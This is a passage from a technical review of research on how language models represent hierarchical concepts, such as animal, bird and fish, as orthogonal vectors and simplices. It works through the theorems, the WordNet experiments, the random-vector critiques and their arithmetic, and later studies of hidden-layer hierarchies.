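where A is an invertible matrix and u₀ is the new origin. To compensate, the activation h becomes A⁻ᵀh, the inverse transpose of A times h. In these coordinates, a contrast should have the same direction in both spaces. For example, Park and colleagues explained in their ICLR talk that the difference between the activations for "She is the" and "He is the" should match the difference between the unembedding vectors of "queen" and "king".

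They estimate A by whitening the unembedding vectors, counting every token equally, and use the average unembedding vector as u₀. For any two vectors a and b, the covariance between the scores a · g(y) and b · g(y) of a randomly drawn token is then a · b, so two directions are orthogonal exactly when the tokens' scores along them are uncorrelated. Sex and language plausibly meet this condition if French and English words are about equally likely to refer to women. However, the correlation depends on which tokens are in the vocabulary, and rare tokens count as much as common ones.

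### Every member gets the same score

The steering requirement determines how a concept's vector relates to individual words. Let d be a unit vector that represents "animal". Adding d to the activation changes the log odds of token y against token z by d · (g(y) − g(z)). This change must be positive if only y is an animal. It must be zero if both are animals, because the contrast between them is subordinate to "animal", and also if neither is, because the contrast lies entirely within "not an animal".

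All animals therefore have one score along d, and all other tokens have a lower one. Moving the origin sets the lower score to zero, which gives Park and colleagues' Theorem 4:

d · g(y) = b if y is an animal, and 0 otherwise,

for some b > 0. "Cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog" is.

The same origin has to work for all concepts. Such an origin exists if the concepts' directions are linearly independent, which is possible for at most 2,048 concepts in Gemma-2B. The average unembedding vector approximates this origin, since a random word then scores close to zero on any direction.

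The theorem also supplies a length for the concept vector. The direction d doesn't determine one, because any positive multiple of d would steer towards animals, and subtracting one concept from another requires lengths. Park and colleagues give the vector for "animal" the length b. If c(w) is the concept vector of attribute w, then c(w) · g(y) = ‖c(w)‖² for every member y and 0 for every other token.

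They don't expect gradient descent to find such exact representations. The members' scores should instead cluster around b, with a spread that is small compared with b. An exact solution for "animal" would have to satisfy 256,000 equations, one for each of Gemma's tokens, with only 2,048 adjustable numbers.

### Four kinds of right angle

Theorem 8 contains four statements about vectors that meet these conditions. In the organism tree, they give the following right angles.

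| Statement | Vectors at right angles |
|---|---|
| (a) A concept and the step to a narrower concept | animal, and bird − animal |
| (b) A concept and the difference between two narrower ones | animal, and bird − fish |
| (c) The difference between two concepts and a difference within one of them | animal − plant, and bird − fish |
| (d) Two successive steps down the hierarchy | animal − organism, and bird − animal |

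Statement (a) is the basic form of hierarchical orthogonality. The proof uses the scores of tokens along c(bird) − c(animal), which are ‖c(bird)‖² − ‖c(animal)‖² for birds, −‖c(animal)‖² for other animals and 0 for everything else. Adding this difference to an activation therefore makes birds more likely relative to other animals, without changing the odds between two birds, two other animals or two non-animals. The difference thus represents the contrast between birds and other animals, which is subordinate to "animal", so steering towards "animal" must not change it. Park and colleagues argue that this makes c(bird) − c(animal) orthogonal to c(animal) under the causal inner product.

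The other statements follow quickly. Subtracting (a) for fish from (a) for bird gives (b). For (c), one also needs "plant" to be perpendicular to bird − fish, which holds because steering towards plants must not change the odds between two non-plants. For (d), write o, a and b for the vectors of organism, animal and bird. By (a), o · a = o · b = ‖o‖² and a · b = ‖a‖², so

(a − o) · (b − a) = a · b − ‖a‖² − o · b + o · a = 0.

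Statement (a) also implies that narrower concepts have longer vectors. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the "bird" vector is the squared length of the "animal" vector plus the squared length of their difference.

### How much the inner product contributes

The steering requirement would not produce these right angles without the causal inner product. Suppose the only animals are "eagle" at (1, 1) and "trout" at (1, −2), and every other token is at the origin. The vector for "animal" is (1, 0), and both animals score 1 on it. The vector for "bird" is (1.2, 0.6), on which "eagle" scores 1.8, the vector's squared length, and "trout" scores 0. Both vectors steer perfectly, but the step from "animal" to "bird" is (0.2, 0.6), which is at 72 degrees to the vector for "animal". A linear change of coordinates that moves "trout" to (1, −1) and keeps "eagle" in place makes the angle 90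 degrees.

Whitening chooses nearly the right coordinates whenever the scores are exact, and the reason has nothing to do with animals. Let p be the share of the vocabulary that belongs to a concept whose vector has length b. A random token scores b² with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its score is b⁴p(1 − p). After whitening, the variance must also equal the squared length of the vector, b². Therefore

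b² = 1 / (p(1 − p)).

In the same way, the covariance of two concepts' scores gives the inner product of their vectors. If 1,000 of Gemma's 256,000 tokens are animals and 100 of those are birds, the animal and bird vectors have squared lengths of about 257 and 2,561, and their inner product is 256. The angle in statement (a) is then 90.07 degrees.

This calculation uses only the sizes of the sets and the fact that one contains the other. An arbitrary set of 1,000 tokens and an arbitrary subset of 100 would give the same angle if the model had exact vectors for them, so Park and colleagues also ran controls with shuffled unembeddings. The result specific to meaning is that a model has such vectors for animals and birds, especially vectors that also give the right scores to words left out of the estimate.

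In the exact theory, the vector for "bird" is no closer to "fish" than to "tree". If each concept has 100 tokens and they share none, the calculation gives a cosine of −0.0004 for both pairs. The hierarchy therefore appears only in the relation of each concept to its ancestors.

### Polytopes and simplices

Park and colleagues use the vectors for single features to represent a category as the convex hull of its members' vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. This shape is a polytope, the general term for shapes such as polygons and polyhedra. Every finite list of concepts has one, even if the concepts are unrelated, as in {dog, sandwich, running}.

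For a category to be a simplex, its vectors must be in general position. Park and colleagues show that this holds if the model can produce every probability distribution over k mutually exclusive attributes, in which case their vectors form a simplex in k − 1 dimensions. With single words, for example, if the vector for "fish" lay halfway between those for "mammal" and "bird", its score would always be the average of theirs, and the model could never rank "fish" last. If the three vectors form a triangle instead, moving towards "fish" at right angles to the side between "mammal" and "bird" makes "fish" more likely without changing the odds of "mammal" against "bird". The argument extends to larger categories by induction.

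In the paper's June 2024 abstract, Park and colleagues described simple categories as simplices. In the conference version, they referred to polytopes in the abstract and moved the result about simplices to an appendix. The more cautious wording is better, because almost any three vectors in 2,048 dimensions form a triangle, whether or not they belong together. The argument also does not imply that the simplex is regular. In the whitened calculation above, the squared distance between two exclusive concepts is close to 1/p + 1/q, where p and q are their shares of the vocabulary, so the corners are equally far apart only if the members of the category have equal numbers of tokens.

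Theorem 4 leads to a stronger prediction about individual words. The differences between the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish span a subspace. When every token is projected onto it, all the mammals should land on a single point, all the birds on another, and likewise for reptiles and fish. Every token outside the category should land at zero. Unrelated vectors could form a tetrahedron without having this property.

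### A hierarchy as a direct sum

Each category in a hierarchy has such a subspace of differences. By statement (c), the subspace for {plant, animal} is perpendicular to the one for {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, which is perpendicular to the one for {elephant, tiger, dog}. Park and colleagues describe this arrangement as a direct sum of simplices, which means that a vector in the combined space splits in exactly one way into a part for each category. In this example, the parts have one, three and two dimensions. Changing the part for kinds of animal, say from mammal to bird, does not change the part that separates plants from animals.

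The organism tree has three categories with two members each, so its direct sum has three dimensions: plant against animal, flower against tree, and bird against fish. The three smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the tree's Laplacian make the same splits. Statements (b) and (c) both hold in the truncated embedding that keeps only those three eigenvectors, so neither distinguishes the orthogonal picture of this tree from the smooth one. Statements (a) and (d) are more promising, because the angle between the step from organism to animal and the step from animal to bird is 72 degrees in the truncated embedding and 90 degrees in the complete one.

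### A parent made of its descendants

The Pythagorean embedding satisfies all four statements if the root is at the origin. As in Park and colleagues' account, each narrower concept is the broader one plus a vector in a new perpendicular direction. The important difference is that "animal" is a node with its own position in the Pythagorean embedding, while for Park and colleagues it is the set of all tokens for animals, including those for birds and fish. That set may include the word "animal" itself, but the word has little influence because every concept in their experiments has at least 50 words.

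Because of this, the positions of the nodes can't serve as both token vectors and concept vectors. In the Pythagorean embedding, bird is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and fish is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), so their inner product is 1, but Theorem 4 requires the token "fish" to score 0 on the vector for "bird".

The exact whitened calculation and the Pythagorean embedding also place the parent differently. Suppose mammals, birds, reptiles and fish have equal numbers of tokens and together include every animal. In the whitened calculation, the vector for "animal" then lies almost exactly at the centre of the tetrahedron that the four kinds form. The steps from the parent to any two of its children make an angle of about 109 degrees, whereas in the Pythagorean embedding they are perpendicular. The same 109-degree angle appeared earlier for a star-shaped tree, when we dropped the eigenvector that separates the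 centre from the leaves.

A similar thing happens if the concept vector is the average of the members' vectors, and Park and colleagues note that their estimates resemble such averages. If a category's subcategories cover it without overlapping, its average is a weighted average of theirs.

This makes statements (a) and (d) less useful for distinguishing the two pictures. In the truncated embedding of the organism tree, bird is at (−0.86, 0, 0.71) and fish at (−0.86, 0, −0.71). If "animal" is the average of its leaves, it is at (−0.86, 0, 0), and the step from it to bird, (0, 0, 0.71), is perpendicular to it. The angle of 72 degrees arose only because the Laplacian gives animal a separate position at (−0.63, 0, 0). With parents defined by their descendants, all four statements hold in both the complete and the truncated embedding of this tree. A less symmetrical tree could distinguish the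 two pictures, but finding right angles in a model's concept vectors doesn't by itself show that the model has the Pythagorean geometry.

### Estimating a concept vector

To look for these vectors in a model, Park and colleagues need a direction on which the members of a concept score alike and far from zero. They adapt linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding the direction that best separates groups compared with the spread inside them. Let m be the average of the members' whitened unembedding vectors and C their covariance matrix. The estimated direction is

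d = C⁺m / ‖C⁺m‖,

where C⁺ is the pseudoinverse of C, and the concept vector is (d · m)d. Its length is the average score of the members along d, as Theorem 4 requires.

Multiplying by C⁺ gives more weight to coordinates on which the members vary less. Suppose the average is (2, 2), with variances of 0.25 and 1 and no correlation between the coordinates. The estimate is then (2.35, 0.59), which lies mostly along the first coordinate. The standard deviation of the members' scores along this direction is 22 per cent of their average score, against 28 per cent along the direction of the plain average. Park and colleagues also found that in Gemma the scores of words vary more along the plain average than along this estimate.

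The covariance matrix is hard to estimate because it has about 2.1 million distinct entries in 2,048 dimensions, and a concept may have as few as 50 words. Park and colleagues therefore use the Ledoit–Wolf method, which pulls the estimate towards a multiple of the identity matrix. The stronger the pull, the closer the concept vector is to the plain average.

### Concepts from WordNet

The concepts come from WordNet. For each synset, Park and colleagues collected the words in all the synsets below it and added plurals, verb tenses, and capitalized and lowercase versions. They used tokens that begin with a space, because these stand for whole words. They kept the 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They merged any parent that had only one child with that child, and chose one parent for any synset that had several.

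To check whether the vectors exist, Park and colleagues estimated each one from 70 per cent of the words and scored the remaining 30 per cent. A word's score divided by the squared length of the concept vector should be 1 for a member and 0 for any other word. They report that this works for most noun and verb synsets in Gemma and most noun synsets in LLaMA-3.

The test uses words held out of the estimate, which matters because a vector in 2,048 dimensions can easily fit 35 training words. The comparison group is less demanding, since it consists of random words from the vocabulary, most of which have nothing to do with the concept. Under the theory, "trout" should also score zero on the vector for "bird", but the random words include few such close relatives to test this.

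WordNet's subdivisions of "animal" include "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", which are awkward to illustrate, so for their plots Park and colleagues used lists of animals and plants generated with ChatGPT and checked by hand. They divided the animals into mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects. They then projected all the tokens onto planes and three-dimensional spaces spanned by the concept vectors. The members of each group cluster near the point the theory predicts, and most of the vocabulary lies near zero. The triangle for mammal, bird and fish is perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

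### Similarity and distance in WordNet

Park and colleagues then compared a heatmap of the shortest path between each pair of noun synsets in WordNet with a heatmap of the cosine between their concept vectors. Synsets that are close in WordNet tend to have high cosines, so blocks of related concepts appear in both. An enlarged view of the descendants of "animal" shows this pattern for siblings as well as for parents and children.

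The theory predicts high cosines between parents and children. By statement (a), the cosine is the length of the parent's vector divided by that of the child's, or 0.32 in the example of 1,000 animals and 100 birds. The exact theory does not predict the similarity between siblings, because it makes the vectors of mutually exclusive concepts almost perpendicular. Shuffling the unembeddings among the tokens preserves the cosines between nested sets but removes those between siblings, so the similarity between siblings depends on what the model has learned about the words.

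Because the coordinates are whitened, a positive cosine between two concept vectors also means that tokens that score high on one tend to score high on the other. Theorem 4 rules this out for mutually exclusive concepts such as bird and fish. The estimated vectors thus depart from the ideal of changing one concept in isolation, and the departures follow the hierarchy. They tell us more about how a model encodes a taxonomy than the right angles do, since nested sets produce right angles anyway. The cosine also depends on the concepts' depth in the hierarchy, so the heatmaps don't show whether squared distances between vectors grow in proportion to tree distance.

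### Right angles and the role of whitening

For statement (a), Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each concept's parent vector and the step from that parent to the concept. For statement (d), they computed the cosine between the step from grandparent to parent and the step from parent to concept. The cosines are close to zero for nouns and verbs in Gemma and for nouns in LLaMA-3. High dimension alone doesn't explain the result for (d), because the cosines are not near zero when the parent and grandparent vectors are chosen at random.

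When they centred Gemma's unembedding vectors but didn't whiten them, the cosines for the noun hierarchy moved away from zero. They cite this as a reason to use the causal inner product. One would also expect it from the calculation with set sizes, where nested sets give right angles only after whitening. The experiment shows that the orthogonality depends on the inner product, but it doesn't show that whitening recovers the causal relations between concepts.

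*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides independent evidence for whitening. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each vector as a combination of a few of them. This paper's version has top-level features with more specific features beneath them. When it was trained on an unembedding matrix without whitening, its features had no coherent meaning. This supports whitening as a practical step, although whitening may help simply because it stops a few directions with large variance from dominating. The paper also reports that adding a loss term to reward orthogonality had no obvious advantage on the unembedding matrix.

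Park and colleagues suggested that sparse autoencoders should account for hierarchy. Most work on them looks for separate features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird", but by statement (a) these vectors overlap and may be hard to disentangle. "Animal", "mammal − animal" and "bird − animal" would be easier to separate, at least between one level of the hierarchy and the next.

### The steering test

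The last experiment tested the requirement that the theory started from. Park and colleagues added differences between concept vectors to the last hidden activation and measured the change in the logit difference between the two parent categories, animal and plant. (A logit is a token's score before the softmax.) Adding the vector from plant to animal raised the difference by 5.13 on average, while adding the vector from mammal to reptile changed it by −0.06, with standard deviations of about 1.2.

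A shift of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, whereas a shift of −0.06 lowers them by 6 per cent. On average, steering from mammal to reptile therefore doesn't make animals noticeably more or less likely, as statement (c) predicts. But a shift of one standard deviation changes the odds by a factor of 3.3, so the steering does affect the odds between particular animals and plants, and these effects cancel out on average.

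The experiment adds less to the geometric evidence than an intervention usually would, because at the last layer it measures the same inner products as the projections, expressed as log odds. The result doesn't depend on the text, so the spread presumably comes from differences between words. Park and colleagues also estimated the vectors for this test from all the words in each set, so the shift of 5.13 may be partly due to testing the vectors on the same words used to estimate them.

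### Accepted limits

These results concern only the last layer, because whitening uses the unembedding vectors, which interact directly only with the last hidden activation. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the earlier layers as an open question, though they hope a clear account of the last layer will help with the others. They also report finding no connection to hyperbolic geometry in existing models, but their measurements all use flat inner products and so were unlikely to reveal one.

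The theorems also assume that linear representations exist, and describe what they must look like if so. Park and colleagues say explicitly that they don't try to justify this assumption. The projections of held-out words support it for most of the 957 synsets, but only approximately. The theory doesn't explain why training would produce such vectors. Nava and Wyart later approached that question through word co-occurrence, without assuming exact orthogonality.

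## Controls with random concepts and tests inside the network, 2024 to 2026

Right angles and simplices are evidence of a hierarchy only if categories without a hierarchy don't produce the same pattern. In December 2024, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post expanding on the earlier *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reported that such categories do produce it. The post presents results from rerunning Park and colleagues' code with new word lists. The plots were similar for opposed emotions, for sets of unrelated objects, and for random numbers in place of trained vectors.

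The critique is right about most of the plots, but random vectors fail two of the controls in a later version of Park and colleagues' paper. Interpreting those failures requires some arithmetic.

### Feelings and nonsense

ChatGPT supplied both word lists. One sorts words into six emotions, with "bliss" under joy and "melancholy" under sadness. The other has five categories of about 100 unrelated words each, and the first category begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

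Words for joy cluster around zero on the axis for sadness, which fits Park and colleagues' theory. By their definitions, a vector for sadness separates sad words from all others, so "bliss" should score zero on it, just as "toaster" should. According to the post, "bliss" should have a negative score because joy and sadness are opposites, and a method that makes opposites perpendicular rules out steering in both directions. But a different vector, joy minus sadness, represents the opposition, and one can add or subtract it to steer either way.

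The nonsense categories are more damaging because their words formed the same right angles and simplex as the animal words, even though these categories should have no vectors.

### Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions

The post's main explanation is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.022, which corresponds to an angle 1.3 degrees from 90.

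A few such vectors also form an almost regular simplex. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so here it averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.044. Among five random unit vectors, all ten distances typically lie within about 2 per cent of √2. The averages of five random categories with 100 words each are also almost equally far apart, since they have nearly equal lengths. The post adds that a random vector practically never falls inside the convex hull of a few others, so almost any short list of concepts gives a polytope with one corner for each concept.

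Whitening gives trained unembedding vectors the same typical cosine as random vectors. If we draw two tokens independently from the vocabulary, with whitened vectors g and g′, the average of (g · g′)² is d because the covariance matrix is the identity. The average squared length of a vector is also d. With d = 2,048, a typical inner product is about √2048, or 45, and a typical squared length is 2,048, so the typical cosine is again about 0.022, whatever unembedding matrix we started from.

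This holds only on average over the vocabulary. If 1,000 of Gemma's 256,000 tokens are animals, only one in 65,536 pairs of tokens consists of two animals. Even if all the animals had the same vector, of average length, these pairs would contribute only 3 per cent of the average squared inner product. Whitening therefore makes randomly chosen pairs of words nearly perpendicular, but words in the same category can still have similar vectors.

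The post goes further and concludes that the results follow trivially from whitening and high dimension. It suggests that cosines would have to be clearly smaller than 1/√d to count as evidence. That threshold is sensible for two concepts that share no words, but not for a parent and its child, whose vectors come from overlapping sets of words.

### Words that define their own category

A reader's comment under the post gives another reason why the nonsense plots look convincing. The words for mammals help determine both the "mammal" and "animal" vectors, so they should be expected to score high on both. After checking Park and colleagues' code, the reader added that the vertical axis seems to be the "mammal" vector with its component along "animal" removed. If so, the axes are perpendicular by construction, and the evidence has to come from the positions of the words.

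Suppose each word's vector has 2,048 independent random coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and a category's vector is the average of 100 word vectors. Following Park and colleagues, we score each word by its dot product with the category's vector, divided by that vector's squared length, so that members should score 1 and all other words 0. The 100 words in the average have a mean score of 1, because the category's vector contains a hundredth of each word's own vector. Other words have a mean score of 0, and the standard deviation is 0.22 for both groups. "Penguin" is therefore a clear member of the first nonsense category simply because it was on the list of words averaged.

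Words left out of the estimate do not have this advantage. When Park and colleagues tested such words, they found scores close to 1 with the model's original unembedding vectors but close to 0 after they shuffled the vectors among the tokens. This is the paper's best evidence that the model represents categories such as "animal". The nonsense plots do not weaken it, because a random category would fail the same test.

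The steering experiment lacks this protection, since its vectors come from all the words in each set. If one adds a unit vector for the contrast between two random categories with m and n words, the expected change in the log odds between their words is

√(2048 × (1/m + 1/n)),

with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Two random categories of 160 words each would give a change of 5.1, about the same as the 5.13 for the contrast between plants and animals. The paper's other two examples are stronger. The change was 9.83 for the contrast between fluids and solids and 14.42 for the one between scientists and contestants. Random categories with 50 words, the minimum Park and colleagues allowed, would reach only about 9.1, unless their words had longer vectors than the average token.

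The same vectors hardly affected the narrower contrasts. For example, steering from fluid to solid changed the log odds of food against crystals by 0.38 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.54. But random categories should produce the same result. If both narrower sets lie inside the broader one, all their words contributed equally to its vector, so the two sets should have the same average score.

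### Nested sets

Under statement (a) of Park and colleagues' theorem, a parent's vector is perpendicular to the step from parent to child. Nearly perpendicular random vectors don't explain this result, because they would violate it. If the parent p and the child c are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between p and the step c − p is −0.71 instead of 0, because the step contains −p. Statement (d) requires two successive steps to be perpendicular, but three perpendicular vectors of equal length give a cosine of −0.5.

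When Park and colleagues replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, the cosines moved far from zero. The right angles therefore can't come from high dimension alone, but they need not come from the model's knowledge of animals. The parent's vector may be perpendicular to the step from parent to child because it is an average of the children's vectors.

Let z₁, …, zₖ be the children's vectors and v their average. Call the children interchangeable if they all have the same length and every pair has the same inner product. Then every child has the same inner product with v. The average of these inner products is v · v, because the average of the children is v itself. Each one must therefore equal v · v, and

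(zᵢ − v) · v = zᵢ · v − v · v = 0.

For example, if mammal, bird, reptile and fish are four perpendicular unit vectors, their average is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The step from the average to mammal is (3/4, −1/4, −1/4, −1/4), and its inner product with the average is 3/16 − 3/16 = 0, whatever the four vectors stand for.

If the children aren't interchangeable, the individual inner products can differ from zero, but they still sum to zero because the differences between a set of vectors and their average always do. A study that reported only the mean inner product over all children would therefore find a perfect right angle in any data.

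The post illustrates the point with a vocabulary of six tokens, the letters a to f, in a space with enough dimensions for whitening to make their vectors perpendicular. It calls a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", then gives each blegg a made-up subcategory. These invented concepts pass all of the post's checks for right angles. Strictly, the six vectors can't be perpendicular if the average vector is subtracted first. They form a regular simplex instead, with pairwise cosines of −0.2, but they remain interchangeable, so the result still holds.

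In an appendix, Park and colleagues give a similar derivation. The child is the set "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Each word has a random vector with squared length close to d, and different words are nearly perpendicular. If A and B are two sets of such words, the inner product of their averages is approximately

d × (number of words in both) / (|A| × |B|),

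where |A| and |B| are the numbers of words in the sets. For a child with n words inside a parent with N, this gives d × n/(nN) = d/N. The squared length of the parent's average is also d/N. The difference is zero, so the step is perpendicular to the parent for any n and N.

As this predicts, when Park and colleagues estimated the concepts from all their words, the cosines for statements (a) and (d) were near zero for both shuffled and real vectors. Shuffling destroys any connection between a word and its vector but keeps the birds inside the set of animals.

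### Independent samples

To break the nesting, Park and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 70 per cent of the words for each concept, so some birds in the sample for "bird" were missing from the sample for "animal". The shuffled vectors no longer gave right angles. Their cosines for statement (a) moved to about −0.2, while those of the real vectors stayed near zero. For two random vectors, −0.2 is about nine standard deviations from zero. Park and colleagues point out that this value is far from trivial in a high-dimensional space, and conclude that the right angles reflect the semantic hierarchy.

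The shift to −0.2 is itself a product of the sampling. Take simple averages of random vectors again, with n words in the child and N in the parent. The two samples have 0.7n and 0.7N words, and on average 0.49n words are in both. By the formula above, the inner product of the averages is still d/N, but the squared length of the parent's average has grown to d/(0.7N), because an average over fewer random words is longer. The inner product of the parent with the step is therefore

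d/N − d/(0.7N) = −0.43 d/N.

Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives the cosine. If the samples contain a share q of the words and the parent has r times as many words as the child, it is

−(1 − q) / √(r + 1 − 2q).

| Parent's size relative to the child | Predicted cosine with 70% samples |
|---|---|
| 2 times | −0.24 |
| 4 times | −0.16 |
| 10 times | −0.10 |

A cosine of −0.2 corresponds to a parent with 2.7 times as many words as the child. If the number of words doubles at each level, the same method gives a cosine of −0.27 for statement (d). Park and colleagues' shuffled cosines for that statement also became clearly negative.

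These figures are approximate because the actual concept vectors come from a form of discriminant analysis. They should be close for shuffled vectors. The variance of those vectors is about the same in every direction, so the Ledoit–Wolf method makes the concept vector nearly equal to the plain average. The approximation is rougher for real words.

The cosine is negative because the parent's sampling error appears twice, once in the parent's vector and once, with the opposite sign, in the step. For real categories the cosine is closer to zero because their words have something in common. Averaging cancels the differences between words but not the components they share, so different samples give nearly the same vector. Suppose each animal's vector has length 1 and is the sum of a component shared by all animals and an individual remainder, and the average cosine between two animals is 0.1.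 With 100 animals, 50 of which belong to the child, the predicted cosine is −0.08 instead of −0.24. If the members of the child also share a component of their own, with a squared length of 0.1, it is about −0.03.

The control shows that the words of a WordNet category share a component in Gemma's unembedding vectors and that random sets of words do not, but the held-out scores had already established this. The control adds little evidence for orthogonality as a separate principle, because once the averages are stable, a parent that is roughly the average of its descendants will be roughly perpendicular to the steps from it to those descendants. A loss term that rewarded right angles also gave the hierarchical sparse autoencoder from the previous section no obvious advantage on the unembedding matrix.

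Orthogonality could still have failed if some subcategories scored higher than others on the parent's vector. If mammals scored higher on "animal" than insects, for example, the step to mammal would have a positive cosine with "animal" and the step to insect a negative one. The small cosines for individual synsets suggest that such differences are modest, although the estimator tends to hide them because it favours directions on which members vary little. A stricter test would estimate "animal" without using any birds and then check whether birds score as high on it as other animals do, a result that could not come merely from the set of birds being nested in the set of animals.

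### Child and parent in hidden activations

These controls all use unembedding vectors. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata and colleagues looked for hierarchies in the hidden activations of four Llama and Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested whether a linear map takes a child concept to its parent. They did not test for orthogonality because they regard Park and colleagues' method as inapplicable to these layers.

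For the prompt "Osaka is part of", the model turns an activation at "Osaka" into one that predicts "Japan". Sakata and colleagues approximate this computation with a map Ws + b, where s is the activation of the child (here, Osaka), W is the average derivative of the computation over many examples and b is the average offset. They fit a separate map for each level of a hierarchy, in five domains. They then apply an approximate inverse of the map to activations at the name "Japan", which gives a vector for "part of Japan" in the same space as the children's activations.

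They use this vector in two ways. To classify a city, they pick the country whose vector has the largest inner product with the city's activation. To change the model's answer for Paris, they subtract the vector for France and add the one for Germany at every layer, and count it as a success if Germany becomes more probable than France. They train the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and test them on others. For locations, for example, they train on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test on Asia and Africa. They keep only items the model answers correctly in a multiple-choice test.

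The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline represents each parent by the average activation of its children.

| Domain | Correct parent, average of children | Correct parent, linear map | Answer changed, average of children | Answer changed, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 41% | 68% | 42% | 67% |
| Research topics | 29% | 52% | 5% | 35% |
| People | 47% | 89% | 10% | 65% |
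| Organisations | 35% | 93% | 7% | 57% |
| Organisms | 44% | 72% | 18% | 57% |

The comparison is relevant to the set-inclusion problem because averaging the children's vectors to get the parent's produces right angles by arithmetic. In these layers, such an average represents the parent poorly, and it rarely changes the model's answer outside the domain of locations. The better vector starts from the parent's own name, so the arithmetic of nested averages can't explain its success.

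The results were uneven. The map correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but put cetaceans among the fish, and the intervention failed to make the model treat LeBron James as a tennis player instead of a basketball player. Interventions were less successful in Qwen3 14B than in the smaller models, which may mean that the features it uses for predictions are not linear.

Performance peaked when the inverse map had a rank of 150 to 250, in models with 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. A map trained on one domain often found the right parents in another, but interventions with it succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. Domains therefore share some of the information that identifies a parent, but the directions that control the model's answer are mostly specific to one domain.

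Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the domains have hierarchies of similar shape. In a principal component analysis of the concept vectors, the branches of a hierarchy form separate clusters, and within a branch the first two components often separate the levels. They also compared the shapes of the point clouds using persistent homology, which records the clusters and loops that appear as points are linked at increasing distances. By this measure, the average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary texts. Some of this gap may come from how the data were prepared, because the nouns' vectors came straight from the model, while the concept vectors had passed through the inverse map.

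### Distances and taxonomies under experimental control

Probes can also test for tree distances in hidden activations, as the structural probe did for syntax. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read a node's depth and the distance between two nodes from models solving tree-traversal problems. The probes found low-dimensional subspaces that also worked on new problems, including some outside the training domain. Disabling these subspaces lowered the models' performance, which is stronger evidence that the models use them than probe accuracy alone. The models showed similar but weaker structure in mathematical reasoning. Because the trees were part of the task, the result shows that a model can compute with tree distances, but it doesn't show that a model stores WordNet-like knowledge in the same form.

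*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continued the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, on data that contained an invented taxonomy. A standard clustering method then reconstructed the entire tree without a mistake from the model's representations of the entities. The same method failed on the model before this training, so the clustering, the tokens and the choice of layer cannot explain the success. The studies of WordNet lack such a control. Entities that shared a deeper category also had more similar representations, on average.

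This reconstruction uses no parent vectors, so nested averages cannot produce it. It therefore also does not show where the model places the parents, and the complete and truncated Laplacian embeddings differ mainly in the positions of these inner nodes.

### Concepts that overlap and move

Other work on hidden layers suggests that not all directions are at right angles. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. Each axis is the average difference between the activations for ten pairs of antonyms, at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B or layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. If the axes were perpendicular and equally long, the first three principal components would account for 9 per cent of their variance. They accounted for more than 45 per cent in the smaller model and more than 33 per cent in the larger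 one.

The overlaps between the model's axes follow human associations. In a survey of 1,750 Americans, words' ratings for beauty correlated with their ratings on other scales, and the cosines between the axes predicted these correlations. The cosines also predicted the side effects of steering. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed the activation at "piano" towards beautiful, the model became more likely to call a piano soft.

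Beauty and softness can vary independently, so Park and colleagues' causal inner product should make them perpendicular. The steering results make this a questionable choice in the middle layers, where the ordinary cosine predicts what the model does and a new inner product would hide the connection. The two findings don't contradict each other, since they concern different layers and these axes don't form a hierarchy.

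Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared a word's activation in a neutral prompt with its activation in prompts about, for example, its category or its sensory properties. Across 23 models, the most common direction of change accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance, so each word's activation changed largely in its own way. The direction varied more among abstract words than among concrete ones. A test of hierarchical orthogonality in hidden layers would therefore have to specify the context, because the activations for "animal" and "bird" may change in different directions.

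The relations between these movements were nevertheless similar across models. Hu and colleagues used the similarities between words' movements in one model to predict, better than chance, how held-out words moved in another. They did not examine parent and child concepts, but their result suggests that a hierarchy in one model's activations might well reappear in others.

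## Laplacian eigenvectors as a prediction of learned geometry, 2025 to 2026

Much of the support for the idea that a model's vectors should follow the smoothest eigenvectors of a graph's Laplacian comes from experiments on grids and rings. When a language model processes a long random walk through a grid of words, its activations form a grid, much like the one the smoothest eigenvectors would produce. Trees are a harder test because many of their eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, and because the complete embedding of a tree has the same leading components as the truncated one.

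### Energy on a graph

If each node i of a graph has a number x(i), the Dirichlet energy is the sum of squared differences across the edges:

E(x) = Σ (x(i) − x(j))² = xᵀLx.

If each node has a vector instead, the energy is the sum of the squared edge lengths. Placing every node at the same point brings it to zero, so minimising the energy only becomes interesting under a constraint. Suppose the entries of x must sum to zero and their squares must sum to 1. Write x as Σ cₖzₖ, where the zₖ are unit eigenvectors of L with nonzero eigenvalues λₖ. Then

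E(x) = Σ cₖ²λₖ, with Σ cₖ² = 1.

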